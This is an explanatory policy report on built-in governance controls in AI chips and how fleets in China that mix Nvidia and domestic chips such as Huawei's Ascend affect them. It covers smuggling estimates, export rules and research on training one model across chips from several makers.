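# Built-in governance controls on AI chips in fleets that mix foreign and domestic hardware

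## AI chips, built-in controls and mixed fleets

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature in an AI chip, or in firmware (the low-level software that runs a device) secured by the chip, that reports on or restricts the chip's location or use. Since about 2022, researchers and US lawmakers have proposed several such features. The near-term aim is to stop the smuggling of advanced chips into China, and the longer-term aim is to let countries check each other's compliance with agreements on AI. The proposals rely on the fact that a small number of allied countries hold the supply chain for the most advanced AI chips. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, pointed out that only those countries would need to coordinate for every such chip to carry the feature. But Chinese data center operators can also buy AI chips from Chinese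 firms, which have no reason to build in controls at Washington's request. An operator that owns both kinds can choose which chips to use for each task.

### Chips, clusters and FLOP

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models, which is mostly multiplying and adding large tables of numbers. Nvidia's GPUs are the best-known US AI chips, and Huawei's Ascend chips are the best-known Chinese ones.

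AI chips are used for training and inference. Training a model means passing huge quantities of data through the chips, often for weeks, and adjusting the numbers inside the model (its weights) a little at each step. Inference is the use of the finished model, for example to answer a question. Regulators have mostly focused on training, but extra computation during inference can partly replace it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations of training in a model that answers in one pass, but might take only 10²⁴ in a model that makes repeated attempts and reasons for longer.

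One chip would take lifetimes to train a leading model, so operators join thousands of them into a cluster. The chips must constantly exchange intermediate results, and some links between them are much faster than others. In Nvidia's current system, Vera Rubin, each rack holds 72 Rubin GPUs. According to Nvidia's specifications, each GPU has 3 terabytes a second of bandwidth on NVLink, its own chip-to-chip link, and 0.45 terabytes a second on the ordinary network that joins the racks.

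The usual measure of a computing job's size is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A 2023 US executive order, revoked in January 2025, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. A Rubin GPU does at most 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP a second on 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. At that rate, one GPU would take almost 800 years to complete a job of 10²⁶ FLOP. The 40,000 GPUs in Nvidia's design for a 100-megawatt data center would take about a week at full speed, or two and a half weeks at 40 percent of full speed.

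The count also depends on the number format. The same chip does more than four times as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers, so anyone adding up FLOP across different chips first has to decide which operations to treat as equal.

### Why the United States controls chip exports

Chips are the easiest input to strong AI to withhold. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that data and algorithms are easy to copy, while chips are physical objects whose design and manufacture are dominated by a few firms in the United States and allied countries. The US government worries that China and others could use advanced AI for military purposes, cyberattacks, biological weapons or mass surveillance, so the Commerce Department imposed sweeping restrictions on sales to China in October 2022 and tightened them a year later.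 Enforcement is weak because exporters check buyers against a list of banned organizations, and a smuggler can set up a new shell company for a few thousand dollars. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes a reported case in which a smuggler ordered 2,400 chips through a shell company in Malaysia, installed them in a local data center to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. Neither the seller nor the government had a reliable way to find out who held a chip after export.

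US export rules for AI chips keep changing. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) reports that by February 2026 new licensing had reopened a path for sales to China of the H200, an older Nvidia chip. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in early December Washington still allowed those sales case by case, while Congress was close to adding a ban of at least 18 months on sales of the next generation, Blackwell, to the annual defense bill. Lawmakers have also considered adding the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks, to the same bill.

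### Four kinds of built-in control

O'Gara and colleagues define hardware broadly enough to take in network cards and switches as well as the accelerators, and they note that some mechanisms may need only a software update to existing chips. By function, the proposals fall into four groups:

- Location verification reports where a chip is: the chip signs replies to servers at known places, and the delay limits how far away it can be.
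- Usage records document what a chip has computed, from a bare count of operations to a certificate that identifies the code, data and model.
- Licensing makes a chip stop, or slow to a crawl, unless it holds a valid licence from its maker or a regulator.
- Connection limits cap how many chips can exchange data at high speed, and so how large a cluster the owner can build.

Location checks and usage records only inform somebody, who then has to act. Licences and connection limits constrain the owner directly.

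Similar mechanisms are already used outside AI. CNAS cites the iPhone, whose hardware keeps unauthorized applications off the device, and Google, which checks remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centers. People who distrust built-in controls can point to another of CNAS's examples, the Clipper chip, a US National Security Agency device with a built-in back door that gave officials access to private data.

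### Keys, signatures and what a chip can prove

All four kinds of control rely on the same few security tools. The most basic is a pair of keys, which are two long, mathematically related numbers. The private key stays inside the chip, while the public key is available to anyone. The chip combines its private key with a message to produce a signature, which anyone with the public key can use to confirm that the message came from that chip and that nobody has altered it. A request to the chip usually includes a new random number so that the owner cannot replay an old answer.

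Attestation is a signed message that identifies a chip and the software it runs. Nvidia uses it in Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring service for owners of its data center chips that has been generally available since May 2026, according to Converge Digest (2026). By Nvidia's description, a small program on the server collects measurements of the GPU's firmware and configuration, which are signed with the GPU's own certificates, which trace back to Nvidia. The program sends the result to an Nvidia server, which compares it with reference values that Nvidia generates when it builds the firmware and returns a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or on demand.

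Secure boot runs before attestation, when the chip is starting. It checks the signature on the chip's firmware and lets the chip start only if an approved party, normally the manufacturer, signed that firmware. Without secure boot, an owner could load altered firmware that reports whatever the owner wants, and the attestation would be worth little.

Confidential computing protects a program while it runs. The hardware encrypts the data and the model and isolates them in a trusted execution environment, even from the company that operates the machine. Attestation can then show an outsider which program ran inside. In governance, the Prover is the party that must show it follows a rule, and the Verifier is the party that checks. The Prover might use confidential computing to show the Verifier that a training run stayed under a FLOP limit without handing over the model.

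A signature is evidence about the chip that made it, so a chip with no key produces no evidence in a system that relies on signatures. A domestic chip may well have its own keys, but these help a foreign Verifier only if it trusts the firm that installed them.

### What exists and what is still a proposal

Nvidia already offers security tools for confidential computing on its last three generations of data center chips, Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin. On Vera Rubin, the protection covers a whole rack of 72 GPUs as one unit. Larger systems are harder to protect. The program of CC Summit (2026), an industry conference, lists a talk on Nvidia's work on multi-node systems and describes it as a challenge to attest dozens of GPUs, processors and switches as one trusted system.

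Fleet Intelligence has narrower coverage. It monitors Hopper chips but attests only Blackwell and Vera Rubin, so it does not attest the H200, a Hopper chip that the US government allows into China case by case. Nvidia describes the service as opt-in and customer-installed, and the program on the server can read the machine's state but not change it. TechInformed, relaying a Reuters report, wrote that Nvidia has also shown customers optional software that estimates which country a chip is in from response times to Nvidia's servers. These tools help owners inspect their own chips, but an owner with something to hide can decline to use them.

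Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, sorted the wider field by readiness. Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, went through the literature from 2022 to 2026, merged overlapping proposals into 20 mechanisms, and rated each on a four-point scale. The scale borrows from technology readiness levels, an engineering measure that runs from 1 (a concept) to 9 (a system in regular use):

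- Currently deployable (levels 7–9): production systems or functional prototypes exist.
- Near-term (4–6): the work left is engineering, without basic research.
- Requires R&D (2–3): technically plausible, but with no working prototype.
- Speculative (1): a concept with no clear route to a product.

Ansari took the more cautious rating where sources disagreed. The later paper, *Beyond Training*, uses the same four labels and gives rough timeframes for two of them: two to three years for near-term and five to ten years for R&D.

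About half of the 20 mechanisms are not chip features at all. They include identity checks on cloud customers, power monitoring, site inspections and the export controls themselves. Eight mechanisms earn "currently deployable" in at least one version, and every one of the eight comes from that half. The built-in features rate lower:

| Built-in feature | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Location checks by timed replies | Near-term in software; R&D for versions that strongly resist tampering |
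| Remote attestation | Near-term on commercial hardware; R&D against a hostile state |
| Proof, through confidential computing, of what a job did | R&D |
| A tamper-resistant FLOP counter on the chip | R&D |
| Proof of training from saved snapshots of the model | R&D |
| A separate guard processor in a sealed enclosure with the chip | R&D |
| Off-switches and remote disabling | R&D; disabling is speculative politically |
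| Connection limits in the chip | Speculative |
| Training runs that need several governments' signatures | Speculative |

These hardware ratings are one person's reading of published work, with no expert panel or second rater. *Beyond Training* covers a different set of 20 mechanisms, and a second rater independently scored seven of them, agreeing with Ansari on five and being one step more cautious on the other two. One hardware rating rests partly on the outdated claim that confidential computing on GPUs does not yet work across several chips, which Ansari treats as the central limit on proving what a job did. Vera Rubin now supports it across up to 72 chips. The rating may therefore be a little harsh, though a leading training run uses thousands of chips, and keeping a computation private is only part of proving that it complied with a rule.

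Governments can require these features only while a few friendly countries make nearly all the good chips. Ansari cites an estimate that the features would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that chips with them would take another four years to become widespread. Ansari also estimates that manufacturing will stay this concentrated until around 2032 on pessimistic assumptions and around 2036 on optimistic ones. These dates are rough, but a data center with a mixed fleet is a sign that the concentration is ending.

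### Three senses in which a control can survive

A mixed fleet is all the AI chips one operator or country can use, when they include both foreign chips equipped with a built-in control and domestic chips without it. Whether a chip counts as equipped depends on the mechanism. An H200, for example, is equipped for confidential computing but not for Fleet Intelligence's attestation.

Ansari rates whether engineers can build a feature, not how useful it remains when its owner has other chips. That usefulness depends on the level considered, because a mechanism can "survive" at the level of the chip, the fleet or the job. For example, a location check could work perfectly on every chip that has it without slowing a job that runs on other chips.

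A chip-level mechanism survives in a mixed fleet if it still works on its own chip, and domestic chips elsewhere in the building make little difference to this. The main question is whether the owner can break it. *Secure, Governable Chips* treats this as the basic test, since a mechanism is useful only if it keeps working while somebody tries to get around it. Today's features come from cloud computing, where they mainly protect customers from each other and from their provider. Under export controls, the potential attacker is the owner, who has physical access to the chip. Ansari quotes a report from the research organization RAND, which says that existing features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". But Ansari thinks that although a state laboratory could open and rewire a chip, doing so to thousands of chips one by one is implausible, so the sensible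 standard is that tampering leaves marks an inspector can find. A back door inserted at the factory is a more serious threat because it would affect a whole production run.

At fleet level, the mechanism still has to give the Verifier enough information about all the chips together. O'Gara and colleagues warn that if a Verifier does not know which devices made up a cluster, the operator can report selectively. As a hypothetical example, suppose an operator has 20,000 equipped chips with perfect usage records and 10,000 unequipped chips, each sustaining 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second. Together, the unequipped chips do 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP a second, so they would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 39 days and 10²⁶ in a little over a year. After six months, a Verifier who knew how many unequipped chips there were could rule out a hidden job of 10²⁶ FLOP on them, but not one of 10²⁵. Without that number, the Verifier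 could rule out neither, even with perfect records from the other 20,000 chips.

At job level, the mechanism has to stop or slow a forbidden job. Suppose the equipped chips supply a share *e* of the job's computing power and all shut down when a licence lapses. If the job can continue on the remaining chips, it takes 1/(1 − *e*) times as long. That is five times as long if *e* is 80 percent, twice as long at 50 percent, and a quarter longer at 20 percent. The formula overstates the slowdown if the operator can move other domestic chips over from less urgent work, and understates the effect if the domestic chips lack the memory, fast links or software to run the job at all.

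## How far Chinese data centers mix foreign and domestic chips

About half of the AI computing power inside China comes from domestic chips and half from foreign ones. That split is based on *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analyst's attempt in the newsletter ChinaTalk to count every AI chip that Chinese firms had bought, smuggled in, made or rented abroad by about the end of 2025. The total was 2.8 million H100-equivalents (H100e), with a 90 percent confidence range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. One H100e is the peak speed, on 8-bit numbers, of an H100, Nvidia's leading chip before Blackwell.

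| Where the chips come from | Number of chips | Computing power (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign, bought legally | 1.97 million | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Foreign, smuggled in | 378,000 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Domestic | 2.45 million | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Rented abroad | No count | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |

The numbers of legal and domestic chips are sums of ChinaTalk's figures for each model. The number of smuggled chips comes from a comparison in *Diversion and resale* (2026), a report by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing.

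Without the rented chips, the total is about 1.8 million H100e. Domestic chips make up half of that, and this half would remain if every foreign chip in the country stopped at once. The domestic share could be anywhere from 33 to 58 percent because of uncertainty about smuggling alone.

Other counts roughly agree. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports an estimate from customs records that about 10 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips China makes itself. The 1.8 million H100e would be 9 percent of the world total that ChinaTalk's analyst used. These two shares are not fully independent, because that analyst took many of the sales figures from Epoch. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a second analyst estimated how much computing China's AI models need and also got 2.8 million H100e, but admits that this method involved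 more guesswork.

### Chips bought legally

ChinaTalk is most confident in this part of the count, because the sellers are public companies and most of the chips were versions made for China. Chinese buyers bought about 200,000 A100s before the first US controls in October 2022, then about 240,000 A800s and H800s, which Nvidia designed to comply with those controls. After the rules tightened in October 2023, Nvidia designed the much slower H20 and sold about 1.5 million of them by April 2025.

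H20s therefore make up three-quarters of the legally bought chips but supply less than half of the group's computing power. The H20 has fast memory, which matters more for inference than for training, and ChinaTalk considers the chip arguably better than an H100 at inference. Counting these foreign chips in H100 equivalents understates how much inference they can do.

### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100e, or about 466,000 chips, were smuggled into China through 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e. This estimate is higher than ChinaTalk's. At Epoch AI's median, domestic chips would supply about 45 percent of the computing power in China.

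Epoch used two methods to estimate how much AI computing power has been smuggled into China. The first started from the roughly 157,000 chips reported in indictments and news investigations as missing or sent to China. Two cases account for most of these chips. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware, and Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, reportedly imported about 50,000 more chips than Nvidia later found at its sites. Epoch reduced the total to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then scaled it up on the assumption that investigators detect about a quarter of smuggling, which gave 530,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). The second method multiplied the number of sellers on China's grey market by the volume each one handles, which gave 700,000 H100e.

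The two results are close, but the detection rate is mostly a guess, based partly on analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, and Epoch's range for it is 10 to 80 percent. The published estimates also aren't independent of each other. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) put the 2024 total at about 140,000 chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. ChinaTalk's analyst started from that number, and Epoch borrowed parts of the model behind it. A single news story can also change an estimate a lot, as when the Supermicro case raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

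Trade records provide separate evidence, with China recording $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25 and Malaysia recording only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has admitted to Congress that some of the company's chips ended up in China, Gioino reported in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (2026). But Huang also told senators he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought would divert them there, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to "comply fully" with U.S. policy* (2026).

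### Domestic chips

Huawei supplies more than three-quarters of China's domestic AI computing power. ChinaTalk counts about 600,000 of its Ascend 910B chips and 650,000 of the faster 910C, which together come to 700,000 H100e. The other makers sell many chips but add much less computing power:

| Maker | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 1.25 million | 701,000 |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 470,000 | 70,500 |
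| Cambricon | 170,000 | 44,000 |
| Hygon | 160,000 | 26,600 |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 200,000 | 25,800 |
| Five smaller makers | 195,000 | 36,700 |

These figures rely on company reports and rated speeds. Nobody has publicly tested how much of its rated speed a large Ascend cluster delivers, so the fleet's domestic chips may provide less computing power than their ratings imply.

A national fleet can be mixed even if some of its data centers use only domestic chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia with the capacity of about 81,000 H100s, which is large for China, and estimates that it uses only Huawei's 910B and 910C chips.

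Domestic chips' share is growing faster among new purchases than in the installed fleet. For 2025, the market research firm IDC counted about 4 million AI cards shipped in China, 41 percent of them domestic and 55 percent from Nvidia, according to Dear Hueman. Those 2.2 million Nvidia cards exceed ChinaTalk's count of all the Nvidia chips China has ever bought legally, so IDC presumably includes weaker cards. For 2026, TrendForce (2026), another market research firm, expects domestic chips to take nearly 90 percent of the high-end market. The investment firm Bernstein projects about 50 percent for Huawei and 8 percent for Nvidia, according to Park's *The Great Decoupling*.

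A 90 percent share does not imply a large volume, because Nvidia's sales in China have collapsed. Huawei cannot get enough high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, even with stockpiled and smuggled memory. With Chinese memory alone, the figure could stay around 1 percent through 2028. Chinese operators therefore have good reason to keep their old foreign chips running.

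### Chips rented abroad

Rented chips are the largest and least certain item in ChinaTalk's count. The analyst listed known projects, including a ByteDance and Oracle cluster in Johor, Malaysia, and Tencent and Alibaba projects elsewhere in Southeast Asia. The analyst then gave each project a range of possible sizes and applied a multiplier to account for undiscovered sites. All four major US cloud providers declined to say what share of their computing power serves Chinese firms. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100e sold from 2022 to 2025 are on the rental market.

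Washington has tolerated much of this. Renting chips outside China is generally legal under current US rules, subject to checks on the user and the purpose, according to Epoch AI. The Commerce Department acknowledged only in May that a gap in licensing had let Chinese firms buy high-end AI components without a licence for over a year, according to FDD (2026), a policy brief. Congress is now less tolerant. At a hearing in December, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee called it unacceptable that Chinese developers were reportedly remotely using US chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026).

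The delay in sending data over long distances would hamper a training run spread over many small rentals, but it matters little if the whole run stays inside one large site such as Johor. ChinaTalk's analyst therefore seems to overstate the problem in doubting that Chinese firms can use the rented chips for large training runs because of this delay.

The Southeast Asian projects hold many leading-edge chips, which are faster than any that Chinese firms can legally buy or make at home. A company can therefore have a mixed fleet, with US chips in Malaysia and domestic ones in China, even if each building holds only one kind.

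### Both governments limit the foreign share

In 2026 Beijing did more than Washington to keep H200s out of China. The US side opened first, on January 13, with BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), a statement from the Commerce Department's export control bureau. It promised case-by-case review for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips. The Institute for Security and Technology lists the main conditions:

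- Shipments to China may not exceed half of the equivalent shipments to US users.
- The seller must screen the buyer, disclose likely remote users and prevent unauthorized remote access.
- The chips must pass through a US testing laboratory, so that the government can collect a 25 percent tariff.

None of these conditions requires a control inside the chip. The institute cites an estimate that the policy would let Chinese firms buy just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips Chinese factories were likely to make in 2026.

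Beijing let in far fewer. Early in the year it was reportedly approving imports selectively, in some cases only if the buyer also bought a minimum of domestic chips under a "70:30" ratio. A rule like that produces mixed fleets. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* also describes a government push for data centers to use domestic chips. That push need not remove foreign chips already in service.

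In July, officials told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy some H200s, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total, according to *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (The Straits Times, 2026). Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) saw the purchases as temporary relief for a shortage of training capacity, with self-sufficiency still the goal. ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August. Each company's US licence reportedly covered up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). In practice that meant Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them, according to *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* (Tom's Hardware).

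Nvidia then stopped shipping licensed AI chips to China, although the sales remain legal. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported on November 18 that the company had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products in the quarter to October 25 and had no plans to send more. Colette Kress, interim chief executive at the time, gave no reason for stopping.

It is unclear how many H200s are involved. Reuters reported that several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each, while around 600,000 were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval. The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales, since $2.4 billion would pay for only 120,000 chips even at $20,000 each. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) also quoted a senior Commerce official as saying in mid-July that exports so far had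 been "minimal". Nvidia may not yet have booked most of the 600,000 as sales, or the figure may be too high.

An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so 100,000 of them would add about 5 percent to the computing power inside China. If Beijing released 600,000, the total would grow by a third and the domestic share would drop from half to about 37 percent, not counting chips made in 2026.

### What developers use for training and inference

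Chinese developers seem to prefer Nvidia chips for training and to be using more domestic chips for inference, but the evidence is thin. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* notes that there is little data on which models were trained on which hardware, in China or elsewhere. CNAS looked at 22 notable models that were developed only in China by early 2025 and whose hardware was known. Only two of them had used Chinese chips for training.

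Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that strong Chinese open-weight models (which anyone can download) now run on Ascend and Cambricon chips, and that developers have begun to train some models on domestic hardware. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction* reports that domestic chips offer real competition in inference but still fall short for training. The 910C comes close to the H100 in computing speed but has slower memory.

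Meituan, a delivery and services firm, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on a cluster of 50,000 domestic accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether this is technically plausible. If it is true, a Chinese firm can already do a very large training job without foreign chips, and controls on Nvidia hardware would not affect it. The same article discusses a leaked transcript in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, talks in detail about Huawei's systems. The leak is weaker evidence of what DeepSeek runs than a company statement would be.

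Purchases give a little more evidence of how far data centers mix chips. Alibaba makes its own chips, has US approval to buy H200s and has projects in Southeast Asia, so it can draw on all the main legal sources of chips at once. DeepSeek was discussing Huawei's systems the same summer Beijing cleared it to buy H200s.

If training relies heavily on foreign chips, a control on those chips would affect training more than their half share of computing power implies. Splitting the work by task also lets an operator avoid the difficulty of running one job on chips from two makers.

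### How many foreign chips carry an active control

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence can probably attest almost none of the chips in China. It does not attest chips older than Blackwell, and all the Nvidia chips that China has bought legally are older. About 1.6 million of these are H20s and H800s, which are Hopper chips like the H200, and the service can only monitor them. About 320,000 are A100s and A800s, which are older still and which the service does not support.

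Most of the chips in China that support attestation were smuggled in. Epoch AI estimates that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, which would be roughly 140,000. That is about 6 percent of the foreign chips in China but close to a third of their computing power, since a Blackwell B200 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100. Their owners also have the strongest reason to keep them away from Nvidia's servers. According to Xinhua, Huang told the Senate in December that Nvidia had deployed Fleet Intelligence "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling". The service is voluntary, however, and there appears to be no public count of enrolled chips.

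Older chips may gain some features. Nvidia's location software needs no new hardware because it uses data that chips in data centers already send. In December 2025, Nvidia was testing the software and considering support for generations before Blackwell, according to Evertiq's *Nvidia pilots chip-tracking software amid rising smuggling concerns* (2025). But an owner in China would still have to install the software and let it contact Nvidia. The prospects are better outside China, because the rented fleets contain many newer chips and often belong to cloud companies that need US approval to buy more.

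## How one AI job is divided among chips of different makers

For an operator with chips from two makers, the simplest approach is to give each maker's chips separate jobs. Splitting one job between them makes sense mainly when neither group is large enough alone. *HETHUB* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model with 70 billion parameters (weights) that takes 900 H100s over ten months to train. A company with 500 H100s, 400 Huawei chips and 700 AMD chips could not do this on any one group, but by the speeds the paper lists, the three groups together are equivalent to 896 H100s.

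Most published systems for splitting jobs this way come from Chinese laboratories and companies. The researchers cite chip shortages, geopolitical tension and the wish to keep older chips in use. *H2* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, states that industrial clusters typically already contain chips from several vendors.

### Three ways to divide a training run

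A language model is a stack of layers that takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. In each training step, the chips run a batch of text forward through the layers, then work backward from the errors to find the gradients, which show how each weight should change. They then update the weights. A large run takes many thousands of steps.

In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a complete copy of the model and processes a different share of the batch. At the end of each step, the groups add their gradients together in an operation called an all-reduce. Each chip receives the total, so every copy of the model makes the same update.

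Tensor parallelism splits the tables of weights inside each layer among several chips. Each chip then has only part of the layer's result, and the chips must combine the parts, in a step called an all-reduce, before they can go on. According to Tang and colleagues, the forward pass alone takes two all-reduces per layer, which would be 192 for each piece of text in their 96-layer model. Engineers therefore normally keep tensor parallelism inside one server, where the links are fastest.

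Pipeline parallelism splits a model into stages of consecutive layers. One group of chips computes the first stage and sends its output, called activations, to the group that holds the next stage. In the backward pass, gradients for those activations travel the other way. The operator divides the batch into micro-batches so the first stage can start on a new one while later stages work on earlier ones. Some chips still sit idle while the pipeline fills at the start of each step and empties at the end.

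Large runs usually combine pipeline, tensor and data parallelism. For example, a pipeline stage might consist of many servers, with tensor parallelism inside each server and data parallelism between them.

Xu and colleagues give a simple formula for the data that one micro-batch sends from stage to stage, in bytes:

traffic = B × L × H × 2

B is the number of text sequences in the micro-batch, L is the number of tokens in each sequence, and H is how many numbers the model uses to represent a token. Each number takes two bytes. In H2's model, one sequence of 4,096 tokens with 8,192 numbers per token takes 67 megabytes. A batch of 8 million tokens sends about 131 gigabytes across each stage boundary, and the same amount back. The gradients for the model's 100 billion parameters take 200 gigabytes at two bytes each. The pipeline moves less data than data parallelism would, but the difference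 is small at this batch size and would reverse with a batch above about 12 million tokens.

### Why pipeline stages suit unlike chips

The main advantage of pipeline stages is that they need only a simple connection between different makers' chips. Each maker has its own communication library for moving numbers between its chips (NCCL for Nvidia, RCCL for AMD and HCCL for Huawei), and these libraries do not work with each other. At a pipeline boundary, one chip only has to send numbers and another to receive them. An all-reduce also involves arithmetic on the numbers in transit, and the code that does this on one maker's chips will not run on another's.

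Pipeline parallelism also lets a chip send one micro-batch's activations while it computes the next, so much of the transfer adds no time. In tensor parallelism, the chips have to wait for each other inside every layer.

This arrangement also fits how companies buy chips. Accelerators come in complete servers, and the chips inside a server are normally all the same (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2026, *HetCCL*). Different makers' servers can share a standard network that supports remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which the network card reads and writes an accelerator's memory directly. Without RDMA, data has to pass through the main processor's memory at both ends. In H2's tests, direct transfer between different kinds of chips cut the delay about tenfold on average.

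Finally, an operator can give more layers to faster chips and choose different settings for each stage. Early stages need more memory because they hold the results of more unfinished micro-batches, so the operator can assign them to chips with large memories.

HetCCL is meant to make the harder operations work across makers too. For an all-reduce, each maker's chips do the arithmetic with their own library, and HetCCL handles only the transfers between these groups of chips. It reached 97 percent of the bandwidth of single-maker operations and 17 to 19 times the bandwidth of Gloo, a common library that sends data through the main processor. Training sped up by 9.1 percent on a model of 3 billion parameters and by 16.9 percent on one of 8 billion. These models are small, but the results suggest that incompatible libraries are a temporary obstacle.

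### H2: four types of chip in one run

The most detailed published test of a large mixed run is H2, from May 2025. It trained a model of 100 billion parameters on four types of chip, which the paper calls A to D without naming their makers. Nvidia's A100 appears only as a reference, and the mixed clusters contained none. The team first measured each type alone, on 256 chips:

| Chip | Peak speed, A100 = 1 | Memory | Tokens per second per chip |
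|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5–1 | 96 GB | 136.9 |
| B | 0.5–1 | 64 GB | 143.7 |
| C | Under 0.5 | 32 GB | 46.2 |
| D | 1.5–2 | 32 GB | 99.5 |

Chip D has the highest peak speed but comes third in practice. Its memory is too small for its share of the model, so it has to keep some data in the main processor's memory and fetch it back.

For the mixed runs, each pipeline stage used only one type of chip. A search program chose how many layers each type should get, which took it less than 13 seconds. The team then compared the mixed cluster's throughput with the sum of what the same chips had achieved separately:

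| Mixed cluster | Batch held at 2 million tokens | Enlarged batch |
|---|---|---|
| 768 chips (A, B and C) | 89.56% | 109.03% (6 million tokens) |
| 1,024 chips (A, B, C and D) | 77.45% | 104.29% (8 million tokens) |

A result above 100 percent is possible because a chip that trains the whole model alone also has to do the parts that suit it badly, which lowers the sum of the separate runs. Chip B, for instance, has too little memory for the early stages, so when it works alone it discards intermediate results and recomputes them later. In a mixed pipeline, chip A has more memory and handles the early stages, and chip B can take later ones without recomputing.

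Batch size explains most of the difference between the two columns. Each separate run processed 2 million tokens per step on 256 chips. When 1,024 chips share the same 2 million tokens, each pipeline gets fewer micro-batches and spends more of the step filling and emptying. In the small-batch runs, adding the 256 D chips raised total throughput by about 9,600 tokens a second, less than 40 percent of what those chips produce alone.

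It is unclear which column is the better guide to a leading training run, but the lower figures may be more realistic for a very large mixed cluster. Large batches are normal, but leading developers also use far more chips. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ETH*, note that DeepSeek-V3's batch held at least 251 times as many sequences as the model has layers, which works out to about 60 million tokens. Spread over the 40,000 GPUs of a 100-megawatt data center, that would be only 1,500 tokens per chip, less than the roughly 2,000 per chip in the run that reached 77 percent.

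H2 also measured the slowdown from removing various optimizations, using 1,408 chips of types A and B. Sending data by ordinary TCP, through the main processors, made each step take 10.1 percent longer. Giving every stage the same number of layers made each step take 26.4 percent longer, so matching the work to the chips affected speed more in this test than the method of sending data.

Different chips also produce slightly different numbers, because their makers order and round the arithmetic differently. To measure the effect, the team trained a model of 20 billion parameters on each type of chip for 300 steps and compared its loss, a measure of prediction error, with the same run on A100s. The average differences were 0.39 percent for chip A, 0.48 for B, 0.58 for C and 1.22 for D, all within the team's limit of 1.5 percent. These figures don't show whether the loss was higher or lower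 than on the A100, and the team tested each type of chip separately. The results are decent evidence that the software works on all four, but little evidence of how a long mixed run would turn out.

### Other attempts to mix chips in one run

Mixed training had already reached this scale in 2024, when HETHUB trained models of up to 140 billion parameters on 128 AMD chips and 640 of an unnamed "accelerator A". Only 25-gigabit Ethernet connected the two groups, at an eighth of the speed of the network inside each group. On a 70-billion-parameter model, the cluster reached 91.75 percent of its theoretical throughput, calculated as the average of the two chips' separate speeds weighted by the number of each. If the slower accelerator A chips ran at full speed, each AMD chip contributed about 70 percent of the throughput it delivers alone.

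HETHUB's headline figure of 97.49 percent comes from a different cluster, which joined AMD chips to an "accelerator C" across 120 servers. This pairing may be more relevant to China, because accelerator C is probably Huawei's Ascend chip. According to the paper, it uses a library called HCCL, which is the name of Huawei's library for Ascend, although Intel's Gaudi accelerators have a library with the same initials. If accelerator C is an Ascend chip, US and Chinese chips were already sharing training runs in 2024 with little loss of speed.

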